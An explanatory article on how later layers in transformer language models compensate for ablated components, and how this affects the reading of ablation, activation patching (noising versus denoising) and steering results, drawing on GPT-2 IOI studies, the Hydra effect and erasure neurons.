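# Downstream compensation in neural networks and the reliability of ablation and steering evidence

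## How later layers can hide the effect of an edit

Researchers often study a neural network by removing one part of it, or changing that part's activity, and measuring how the output changes. They take the part to be important for the behaviour they are studying if the output changes a lot, and unimportant if it hardly changes. Much work on language models relies on this inference. The examples in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) include searching for circuits (sets of parts that together produce a behaviour), attributing outputs to parts, and testing whether a model has really unlearned something.

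Part of a network can contribute a lot to a behaviour even if removing it barely changes the output, so a small change is weaker evidence that the part is unimportant than it seems. Later parts of the network compute their output from what earlier parts produce, so an edit to an earlier part also changes what the later ones do. Sometimes that later change counteracts the edit, and the output changes less than it would have if everything downstream had stayed the same. This is called compensation, and the interpretability literature usually calls it self-repair when it follows a removal.

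### The forward pass

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that might come next. In a transformer, the standard design, each token position starts out with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that encodes the token. The layers then add to this vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

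stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Whatever a layer has added stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this routinely, clearing out what earlier ones had written. ("Component" means any part that one can edit separately: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations.)

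Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, mixes the contents of their streams according to those weights, and writes a transformed version of the mix into the current stream. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so it is easy to edit one head alone. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron in the layer as responding to a pattern in the stream and adding a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

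Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalizes the vector, bringing it to a standard size. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while many newer models only divide by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one large write changes how much all the others count, even if no later component has changed its own output.

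After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector once more and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so one can infer little about a token's probability from its logit alone. Researchers therefore tend to report a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. A logit difference of 2.57 makes the right answer about 13 times as probable as the wrong one.

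The final residual stream is the sum of what each component writes to it. If the divisor in the final normalization is held at its actual value, the logit difference is also a sum, with one term per component. Each term is that component's direct effect, which is what its own write contributes when later components are held fixed. A component's total effect is the change in output when it is edited and later components can respond.

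### Kinds of edit

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the task. The simplest choice is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this is arbitrary, since there is no reason to treat zero as neutral for most components. Later layers may depend on a head's average output, which zero ablation removes along with the information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Mean ablation removes only what varies across that set, so the choice of set determines what the edit deletes. Resample ablation substitutes the component's value on another input, which keeps the activation realistic but adds some randomness from one draw to the next.

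Activation patching uses the same mechanism, but the researcher chooses the second prompt carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a single component with the saved value, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so the patch changes only which landmark it is, whereas zero ablation would disturb everything the component carries.

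Steering leaves every component in place and adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers use it to try to change the model's behaviour, for instance by making its answers more cautious.

In all these cases, the computation before the edit stays the same, and later components run again on the altered stream unless the researcher freezes them. Compensation can happen during this rerun.

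### Three heads that hardly seem to matter

Much of the evidence on self-repair comes from one small task in one small model. The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". The logit difference is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

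Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use this to reduce attention to "John". Three name mover heads in the late layers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The researchers tested the copying without removing anything, by feeding the stream at a name's position through each head's weights and checking whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, against less than 20% for an average head.

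Removing these three heads harms performance on the task much less than one would expect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the output of all three to zero, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. (Their intact figure is lower than 3.56 because they used a different set of prompts.) Wang and colleagues had also been surprised to find a drop of only 5% with mean ablation.

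Gong and colleagues also computed the direct effects of all 144 heads before and after the removal:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name mover heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the total because MLP layers and the initial token vectors also contribute a little. If every other contribution had stayed the same, removing 2.52 from 2.57 would have left only 0.05, and the model would have been almost equally likely to choose either name. Instead, the remaining heads compensated for about 2.28 of the 2.52 removed.

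Backup heads are heads that matter little in the intact model and more once others are gone. Gong and colleagues give them as the explanation for the recovery, as is usual, but their own figures suggest that backup heads account for only about half of it. The backups gained 1.11, while the other 133 heads gained 1.16 and went from a combined effect against the right name to one in favour of it. Those 133 include two that Wang and colleagues call negative name movers because, in the intact model, they write against the name they attend to. After the knockout both did so less, and one came to favour the right name. Some of the compensation may therefore come from weaker opposition to the right name rather than from backup heads becoming active. Normalization may also contribute, since Gong and colleagues computed each column with the divisor from its own run.

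It is unclear why trained networks behave like this. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training practice that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to be robust to their loss. But dropout cannot fully explain the behavior, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it.

### Contribution, need and reserve

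Asking what a head does can mean asking about its contribution, need or reserve, and the answers differ here. Contribution is what the head adds to the output in the intact run. The three name movers together add 2.52, nearly the whole logit difference. Need is how much the behaviour suffers when the head is missing, and removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28. Reserve is what the head could do if others failed. One of the backup heads has a direct effect of 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 once the name movers are removed.

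A small ablation effect shows only that the model can largely do without the component while its other components are intact. The component may contribute nothing, or it may contribute a great deal that later components replace when it is removed. The effect also does not show whether the component is a backup that would become active if another component failed. Measuring the intact model more closely does not settle this either. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component, and differ from it only after something else has failed.

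The gap between a component's contribution and the model's need for it also appears outside IOI. McGrath and colleagues measured both for every layer of their model on prompts that call for a known fact. For most layers and prompts, the layer's direct contribution was larger than the effect of ablating it. They had expected the opposite, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break whatever depends on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly.

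On the account that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1973, an event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited this test and its known weakness. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing any one changes nothing, so the test misses them all. Mueller also retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, yet the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an edit can change what happens inside the network, sometimes by a lot, but leave the output much the same because later layers offset it.

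Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching, which differ in whether they detect redundant components. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, so it misses both of two redundant components. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, so it detects either one. This second direction helps when both components are active in the intact model. It should help much less with a dormant backup, whose clean activation contains little to transplant.

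Some researchers are not very worried about how compensation affects ablation evidence, because they find that repair is usually partial and ablating an important component still has a visible effect. That seems right for components that contribute a lot. With the same proportion of repair, though, the measured effect of ablating a moderate contributor could easily fall below a study's threshold.

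Large effects also need careful interpretation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, uses zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal, and does not claim to measure how much they normally contribute.

### The same problem in genetics

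Geneticists faced this difficulty long before researchers ablated transformers, because they also studied what a part does by removing it. They deleted or disabled a gene, raised the organism, and looked for defects, but often found none. For example, most single-gene deletions in baker's yeast leave cells that still grow in rich laboratory medium. The missing gene might have been useless, a duplicate gene or another pathway might have taken over its work, or its work might matter only under harsher conditions than those in the laboratory. Biologists could not tell from the deletion alone which of these was true, and they developed terms and experiments to distinguish the possibilities.

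Canalization is the tendency of an organism's development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance. The British embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term in 1942 and later pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley. A push to the side sends the ball up the slope, but it rolls back to the same valley floor.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small loosely resemble cryptic genetic variation. Ablating one of them has little effect while the name mover heads are intact, but a larger effect once those heads are removed. Similarly, cryptic variation consists of genetic differences that have no visible effect until conditions or another gene change. Two flies with different versions of a gene may look identical until heat or a mutation elsewhere in the genome reveals the difference.

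In genetic buffering, the normal activity of one gene keeps differences in other genes from showing. Biologists call such a gene or its protein a buffer. They can test for a buffer by disabling it and checking whether hidden differences appear.

One limit of the parallel with gene deletion is timing. An organism missing a gene can change which other genes its cells switch on as it develops. Ablating a transformer doesn't change its weights, so any compensation has to happen within a single forward pass, through computations learned during training.

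## Choosing which effect to estimate

The two directions of activation patching are called noising and denoising. Noising means running the model on the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, with one component set to its value from the corrupted prompt, which doesn't produce it. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted prompt with one component restored to its clean value. They estimate different quantities, though researchers often call either result "the effect" of the component. For one name mover head in GPT-2 small, the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly nine, and for another they have opposite signs.

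### Four runs of the model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived the relation between noising and denoising from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause among the routes it takes. Here the cause is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and one of the routes runs through the component. If Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference, the calculation needs four runs:

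- Y(clean): the clean prompt, with no patch
- Y(corrupted): the corrupted prompt, with no patch
- Y(clean, component corrupted): the noising run
- Y(corrupted, component clean): the denoising run

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, component corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, component clean) − Y(corrupted)

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean, component corrupted) − Y(corrupted, component clean) + Y(corrupted)

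Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, so their result reads:

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model goes from its corrupted state to its clean one. It is negative if the component has less effect when the rest of the model is clean, as compensation would produce. It is positive if the component depends on the others to have its effect.

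*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) introduced the natural indirect effect and defined it from the baseline condition, which makes it the denoising effect. A paper that reports a "natural indirect effect" may mean either the denoising or the noising effect, so the reader has to check which prompt the model ran on. "Indirect" refers to the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the component. It does not mean that the component's direct effect, from its own write to the output, is excluded. Later components respond to the patch in both procedures.

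In a medical example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when also taking a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the drug's direct effect and its effect through aspirin are both zero. The patient still recovers when taking both, so the whole benefit comes from their interaction. This could not happen in a linear system, where the two effects would add up to the total.

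The residual stream gives every component in a transformer a second route of this kind. The stream's contents pass around each head and MLP as well as through it, and the other heads in the layer add their own outputs. A patch changes one component's output, but this bypass still carries activations from the original prompt. Later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so the patch's effect depends on what the bypass carries.

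### Logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with small logic circuits. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component acts as an OR gate, outputting 1 if at least one of them does. Noising A leaves B at 1, so the output stays at 1 and the noising effect is 0. Denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1, so the denoising effect is 1. The interaction is 0 − 1 = −1.

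An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs do. Noising A now lowers the output from 1 to 0. Denoising A achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, so this time denoising is the procedure that misses the component. The table adds two further arrangements:

| Arrangement | Clean run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run, A clean | Corrupted run | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction |
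|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (A AND B) OR C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last arrangement, C compensates for A in the clean run, and A cannot work in the corrupted run because B is missing. Both procedures give an effect of zero for A, and the interaction is also zero, although A is half of a working mechanism. Using both procedures is better than using one, but it cannot prove that a component is uninvolved.

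AND gates are common where one component depends on an earlier one. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to predict "Prize". Noising detects the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising detects only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A successful denoising patch therefore shows where enough information passes to restore the prediction, but it can miss the steps that produced that information.

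Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used these differences to sort connections into types. They searched GPT-2 small for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed little. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as expected if those heads are interchangeable. The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps, because a longer list from one search makes some ADDER connections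 look like AND or OR.

Most automated circuit searches use noising. A search that tests connections one by one and discards those with little effect will discard the first OR input it tests, then keep the other because the behaviour now depends on it. The order of testing therefore determines which input is kept. Chen and colleagues found that circuits from the combined search reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits of the same size from noising alone, but removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage. The usual check, whether a circuit can perform the task by itself, would not have revealed the parts missing from the noising-only circuits.

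### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by average noising effect and by average denoising effect, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A rank correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
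| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, all names replaced so that none repeats | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names replaced so that none repeats | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

The coefficient counts every head equally, so some of the disagreement may come from shuffling among heads whose effects are close to zero. Still, the pattern fits a bound that they prove on the size of the interaction:

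|interaction| ≤ (size of the change in the component) × (size of the change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are the ones caused by switching the prompt. Curvature is the largest second derivative of the output with respect to the residual stream, over the region that the four runs span. If the later computation is linear plus a constant in that region, the curvature and the interaction are both zero. If the prompts are nearly identical, the two changes are small and the interaction tends to be small too. Very different prompts can produce a large interaction, but they may not, because the bound is only an upper limit.

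The bound also helps explain why good results on some test models are falsely reassuring. Researchers evaluate circuit-finding methods on transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from short programs. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the stream, so effects mostly add. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically zero interaction for every component and input pair they tested. A method that relies on noising alone could do well on these models and still miss components in a trained one.

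The procedures' results also differ outside GPT-2. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), denoising gives the highest scores to the residual stream in layers 17 to 22, while noising gives them to layers 26 to 35. The choice of procedure would therefore have changed which part of the network a study pointed to.

### Misses on both sides

The individual heads of the IOI circuit show what each ranking misses. These figures, also from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, come from 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt uses entirely new names and repeats none of them. Ranks are out of 144, and L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

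| Head and role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| L9H6, name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H10, backup | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L8H6, reduces attention to the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| L5H5, helps to detect the repetition | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |

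Noising makes the strongest name mover look modest and L9H6 look harmful. Treating the interaction as contamination and subtracting it amounts to ranking heads by denoising, but that ranking drops L8H6, the most important head under noising, to 133rd. Nine heads help to detect the repeated name. Noising places all nine in the top 26, while denoising places only L5H5 there.

These heads steer the name movers away from "John" so that they copy "Mary". Denoising misses them because the corrupted prompt contains neither name. Even with the heads' signal restored, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. The heads contribute only in combination with others, so their contribution appears in the interaction term.

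Choosing a closer pair of prompts does not solve the problem either. When the corruption swaps the two names, the interaction nearly vanishes and the rankings agree, but noising then leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads, including L5H5, outside the top 26. Both prompts now contain a repeated name, so these heads presumably carry little that differs between them. Two procedures can therefore agree because both miss the same components. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying several corruptions because patching detects only components that deal with the difference between the prompts.

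A negative interaction is not a reliable sign of backup. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and all four have negative interactions. But for three of them, ablating the name movers barely changed the head's own effect. The interaction compares two states of the whole model, so finding which other component is responsible requires removing components together.

The same dependence on context can reverse a comparison between whole groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Ablating all the heads did less harm on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. One ablation is not enough to measure the importance of the other 118 heads, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but once the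 circuit is ablated they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long argued over similar cases. In an example Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken it, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, her throw preempts his. The OR gate is a case of overdetermination. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, because the active head keeps the backup from having its effect.

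Denoising detects both causes in an overdetermined case, but neither denoising nor noising detects a dormant backup. If the backup fully replaces the main head when that head is missing, noising misses the main head too, and only denoising detects it. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to detect the main head and miss only the backup, but that holds only if the replacement is incomplete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) explains one philosophical remedy, holding part of the situation fixed before applying the test. For preemption, one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed and then removes Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, so her throw was a cause. Measuring a head's direct effect by holding later components fixed applies the same method. Holding actual events fixed doesn't help with overdetermination, where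 both rocks hit. For that case, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock supposes, contrary to fact, that Billy did not throw, and then tests Suzy's throw. Denoising is similar, except that it puts the whole rest of the model into its corrupted state, not just the rival cause.

Another remedy is to stop looking for a single cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) considers a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. Each event is a cause if the fire needed both, but if either would have been enough, the cause is the two together and each is only part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies a related measure that gives each event half the responsibility when either is enough, where the ordinary test gives them none. For a circuit, this would mean reporting a redundant group as the cause instead of ranking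 its members by their separate effects.

It is unclear how often language models contain true overdetermination. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model and thought that parallel causes would usually add up, so each one would be detectable. Chen and colleagues found OR connections in GPT-2 small that suggest overdetermination occurs, but the model is small and their labels depend on cut-offs. The evidence for preemption is stronger and comes from the backup heads.

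### Matching the estimate to the question

A patching result supports a claim about one kind of dependence, but authors often claim more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes the step from "changing these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". The second claim also implies that the components are necessary and that no others could play the same role. Patching also cannot substitute for ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) models the contribution of each carrier of information as its activation times a weight. In this model, the effect of patching a carrier depends on the difference between its activations on two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on one. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect does not limit the size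 of the other.

Researchers should therefore settle the question before choosing the run:

| Question | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| Does the behaviour on this prompt depend on the component's clean value while the rest of the model is intact? | Noising effect |
| Can the component's clean value bring the behaviour back when the rest of the model is in its corrupted state? | Denoising effect |
| Does the component's effect depend on the state of the rest of the model? | Interaction, from all four runs |
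| What does the component itself write towards the answer in the intact run? | Direct effect, with later components held fixed |
| What happens if someone deletes the component? | Ablation effect |
| Could the component take over if another failed? | Its effect after removing the other |

Measuring the interaction for many components takes about twice as many runs as noising alone, because each component needs two patched runs instead of one, and all the components can share the two unpatched runs. A small noising effect alone shows that the model performs nearly as well without the component's clean value on those prompts, for that corruption. Calling the component uninvolved also requires a small denoising effect, the same result under other corruptions, and a test with the likely substitutes removed.

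## Measuring how much later layers restore

When a component has a large direct effect but a small ablation effect, later layers are probably compensating for its loss. Researchers compare the direct effects of all components before and after the ablation to measure how much the later layers restored and identify which layers did so. The percentage restored is easy to misread because it is a net figure and means little for components far from the output.

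### The procedure

1. Run the model normally. Record the output measure, such as the logit difference, and the direct effect of every component.
2. Run it again with one component ablated and everything after it free to respond. The fall in the output measure is the component's total effect.
3. Recompute the direct effect of every later component in this second run, keeping the normalization divisor from the first.
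4. Subtract the total effect from the direct effect that the ablation removed. The difference is the amount restored.

In this made-up example, a researcher sets component A to zero in a model whose logit difference is 3.0:

| | Intact | A ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later head B | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Later head C | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Later MLP layer D | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
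| Everything else | +1.1 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Change of normalization divisor | | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

A's direct effect is 2.0 and its total effect is 0.6, so the rest of the model restored 1.4, or 70% of the direct effect. The last column shows where the 1.4 came from.

Some of these changes work against each other. Head C uses A's output to support the right answer, so ablating A costs the model 0.5 through C as well as 2.0 directly. The other responses have to add up to 1.9 for the output to fall by only 0.6:

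total effect = direct effect + support through later components − compensation

0.6 = 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.9

Gross compensation is therefore 1.9 out of 2.5, or 76%, while net compensation is 70%. Real measurements rarely separate the two this cleanly, because a single head can both lose an input it needed and compensate for the loss, and its direct effect shows only the sum of these changes.

For early components, the net figure can be negative even if later layers compensated for much of the damage. McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of their model had almost no direct effect on the answer but large total effects, presumably because later layers depended on their output. The procedure works best for components that affect the answer directly.

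### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues developed this procedure on a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their prompts were 1,209 factual statements with the last part missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should be completed with "baseball". They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn at the last token, substituting the layer's output on 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit, so that a shift shared by all tokens would not count.

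Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This growth is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Several late MLP layers, which pushed down the logit of the leading token in the intact model, pushed it down less after the ablation.

To see how general this was, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers, for every ablated layer and every prompt. For each ablated layer, they then fitted a line relating this total response to the layer's direct effect. For attention layers past layer 13 the slope was below 1, so the later layers restored only part of what the ablation removed. The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictably the response followed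 the loss, not how much of the loss the model restored.

The often-quoted figure of 70% comes from the paper's conclusion, which reports that the attention and MLP responses together restore about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effects are strongest. The paper gives no separate calculation, so the figure presumably summarizes the fitted slopes. It applies to whole attention layers on one kind of prompt and is not an average over the network. There is no good reason to expect the same figure in another model.

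Other attention layers accounted for more of the restoration after ablations of earlier layers than after ablations of later ones. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the restoration came from MLP layers that pushed the leading token down less than they had before the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues use the equation y = x + f to show why these two responses are hard to tell apart from the totals alone. Here y is the output, x is what the ablated component writes, and f is what a later component writes. If f is always −x, y is zero whether or not x is present. If f is zero while x is intact and supplies the missing value when x is removed, y also stays the same. In both cases x has a direct effect and no total effect, but only in the second does x ever influence the output. The percentage restored therefore can't be used to determine whether the ablation triggered the response or the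 response was already present.

This model was trained without dropout, so McGrath and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that tolerate losing one. They did not test this conjecture.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on general training text, which is a smaller disturbance than ablating a whole layer and a broader sample than factual prompts. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for most of them, and measured the logit of the token that came next in the text. Because a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

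In all the model families, many later-layer heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect. Restoration was usually partial, and some of it came from normalization alone. The amount restored also varied a lot between heads, so Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

The variation within a single head was just as large. In Pythia-410M, later layers appeared to restore part of some heads' contribution on average, but on individual tokens they restored anywhere from almost none of it to more than all of it. When they restored more than all of it, the model gave the right token a higher score without the head than with it. One head had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relation to its total effects. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similarly weak relation for most layers, and it was still weak when smaller parts were ablated.

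The amount restored can also be negative for a head that supports the right token. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head's output. Head C in the made-up example is such a case.

### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct token, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only their sum, 0.3, and the procedure counts the other 0.7 as restored. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

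In Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and identified the neuron that restored the most of the head's effect on each token. Most of these neurons had been suppressing the correct token and did so less after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the restoration. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens.

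These figures overstate how concentrated the response is. Picking the strongest of thousands of neurons after seeing the result will always turn up some large values. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that around 40% of the neurons in the layer changed slightly and largely cancelled each other out, so the top few neurons can add up to more than the layer's whole response. The strongest neurons also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where the head was most repaired.

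*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives a reason for caution before concluding that erasure neurons in newer models are there to correct particular mistakes. Most of these models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies what it reads by a second value, the gate. When the gate closes, the usual gate functions go slightly negative rather than to exactly zero, so the neuron still passes on a small negative multiple of what it read. If the neuron normally writes along the direction it reads, it now subtracts a little of that direction.

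In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, the next MLP layer's output opposed an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size. It opposed the previous layer's output on the current token less than the same layer's output on a different token, so the opposition was not specific to what the previous layer had just written. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function, adjacent layers stopped cancelling each other.

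This doesn't explain McGrath's results, which concern late layers, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured mostly earlier ones. Individual directions also vary widely, and the MLP layers amplified between a fifth and a third of them. But *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that opposing writes are common in general, so a later layer writing against an earlier one is not, by itself, evidence of a specialized correction. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

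### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a side effect of how transformers build up an answer. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, which goes back to work on residual networks in 2017 and 2018, the residual stream holds a current guess, and each layer tends to reduce its error. Researchers usually picture a circuit, by contrast, as a set of specialized parts that each do one step. The two accounts are compatible, and both may apply to the same model.

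The hypothesis makes self-repair unsurprising. Suppose the stream contains a signal that a name should be copied. The first head that can copy the name does so, and also writes something that indicates the copying is done. If that head is missing, the signal remains, and a later head with the same ability responds to it by copying the name.

Rushing and Nanda tested parts of this account. They took the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium, added it to the stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. The head's direct effect fell, and fell further when they added a larger multiple of the output, as expected if the output includes a "done" signal. Other heads wrote more when they received their own output, which fits the account less well.

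Rushing and Nanda also re-examined the IOI heads and found that the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text even with no ablation, so they are not only reserves. When the backup heads were given the residual stream that the main name movers read, they started copying names on the IOI task too. The main and backup heads therefore seem to respond to the same trigger.

Other studies support the more general idea of gradual refinement:

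- *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that shallow layers bring candidate answers to the top of the ranking and deeper layers choose among them. It uses a tuned lens, a probe fitted at each layer to predict the model's final output, so some of the early guessing may be the probe's.
- *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains in accuracy from running a block of layers repeatedly, with no further training.

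*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that removing a layer from the second half of the network had little influence on what later layers computed. This result is more compatible with layers that each add a small improvement to the answer than with layers that correct each other's errors, because a layer can only compensate for a loss that changes what it computes.

Rushing and Nanda themselves give some evidence against the hypothesis. In their experience, the model does not seem to repair the loss of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared. They suggest that some tasks are so basic, or so complex, that a model has dedicated heads for them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) weakens this example. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed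 between 3.6% (in GPT-2 Large) and 63.7% of the gain from induction. Later heads may have responded to the loss, or many heads may already have been contributing to induction before the ablation.

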